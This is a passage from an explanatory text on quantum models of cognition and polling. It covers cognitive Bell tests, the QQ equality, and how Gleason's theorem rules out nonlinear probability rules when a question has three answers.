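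"Non-classical" can therefore mean that the data do not fit a more restrictive classical model that there was good reason to expect, but not that no Kolmogorov model exists. In physics, the restrictive model excludes influences between distant stations, and its failure is surprising. When one person reads two questions together, there is little reason to expect independent answers. A cognitive Bell test would be more informative if two people answered in separate rooms, but ordinary psychology predicts that S would then stay within 2.

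The term can also refer to a pattern that quantum theory predicts and simple classical models do not. Dzhafarov and colleagues argue that quantum mechanics is powerful more because it sets strict limits than because it violates classical ones. They add that the absence of contextuality is no reason to stop using quantum models in psychology. The QQ equality is one of these strict limits, and most polls satisfy it. The limit of 2.83 for S would be another, but models with entangled measurements no longer impose it.

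### The geometry behind the picture

The mechanical picture also takes the geometry of the states and the perpendicular fall from quantum theory without deriving them. Averaging over different ways of breaking does not explain the fall, and Sassoli de Bianchi locates the content of Gleason's theorem in the fall.

To see what the theorem adds, let p be the Born probability of "yes", and suppose the particle lands at a point where a uniform band gives "yes" with probability 3p² − 2p³. At 60 degrees, p is 0.75, and the particle lands at 0.69 instead of 0.5. "Yes" then has probability 0.84 and "no" has 0.16. This rule is acceptable for a yes-no question, because the probabilities add up to 1 for every state and repeating the question is still certain to give the same answer.

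The same rule fails for three answers. If each answer has a Born probability of 1/3, the formula gives each one 0.26, for a total of 0.78 instead of 1. Sassoli de Bianchi reports that requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 eliminates all the nonlinear rules in one family of alternative landing rules. The argument assumes that an answer's probability does not depend on which other answers are possible.

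Physicists have good evidence for this condition, but it is doubtful for opinions. A pollster could test it by offering one group "yes", "no" and "don't know", and another group "yes", "not now" and "never". If "yes" has the same axis on both forms, its share of the answers should be the same too. But people who would tick "don't know" on the first form might well tick "yes" on the second, which has no neutral option. A quantum model could then give "yes" a different axis on each form, but Gleason's theorem would no longer connect the two probabilities.
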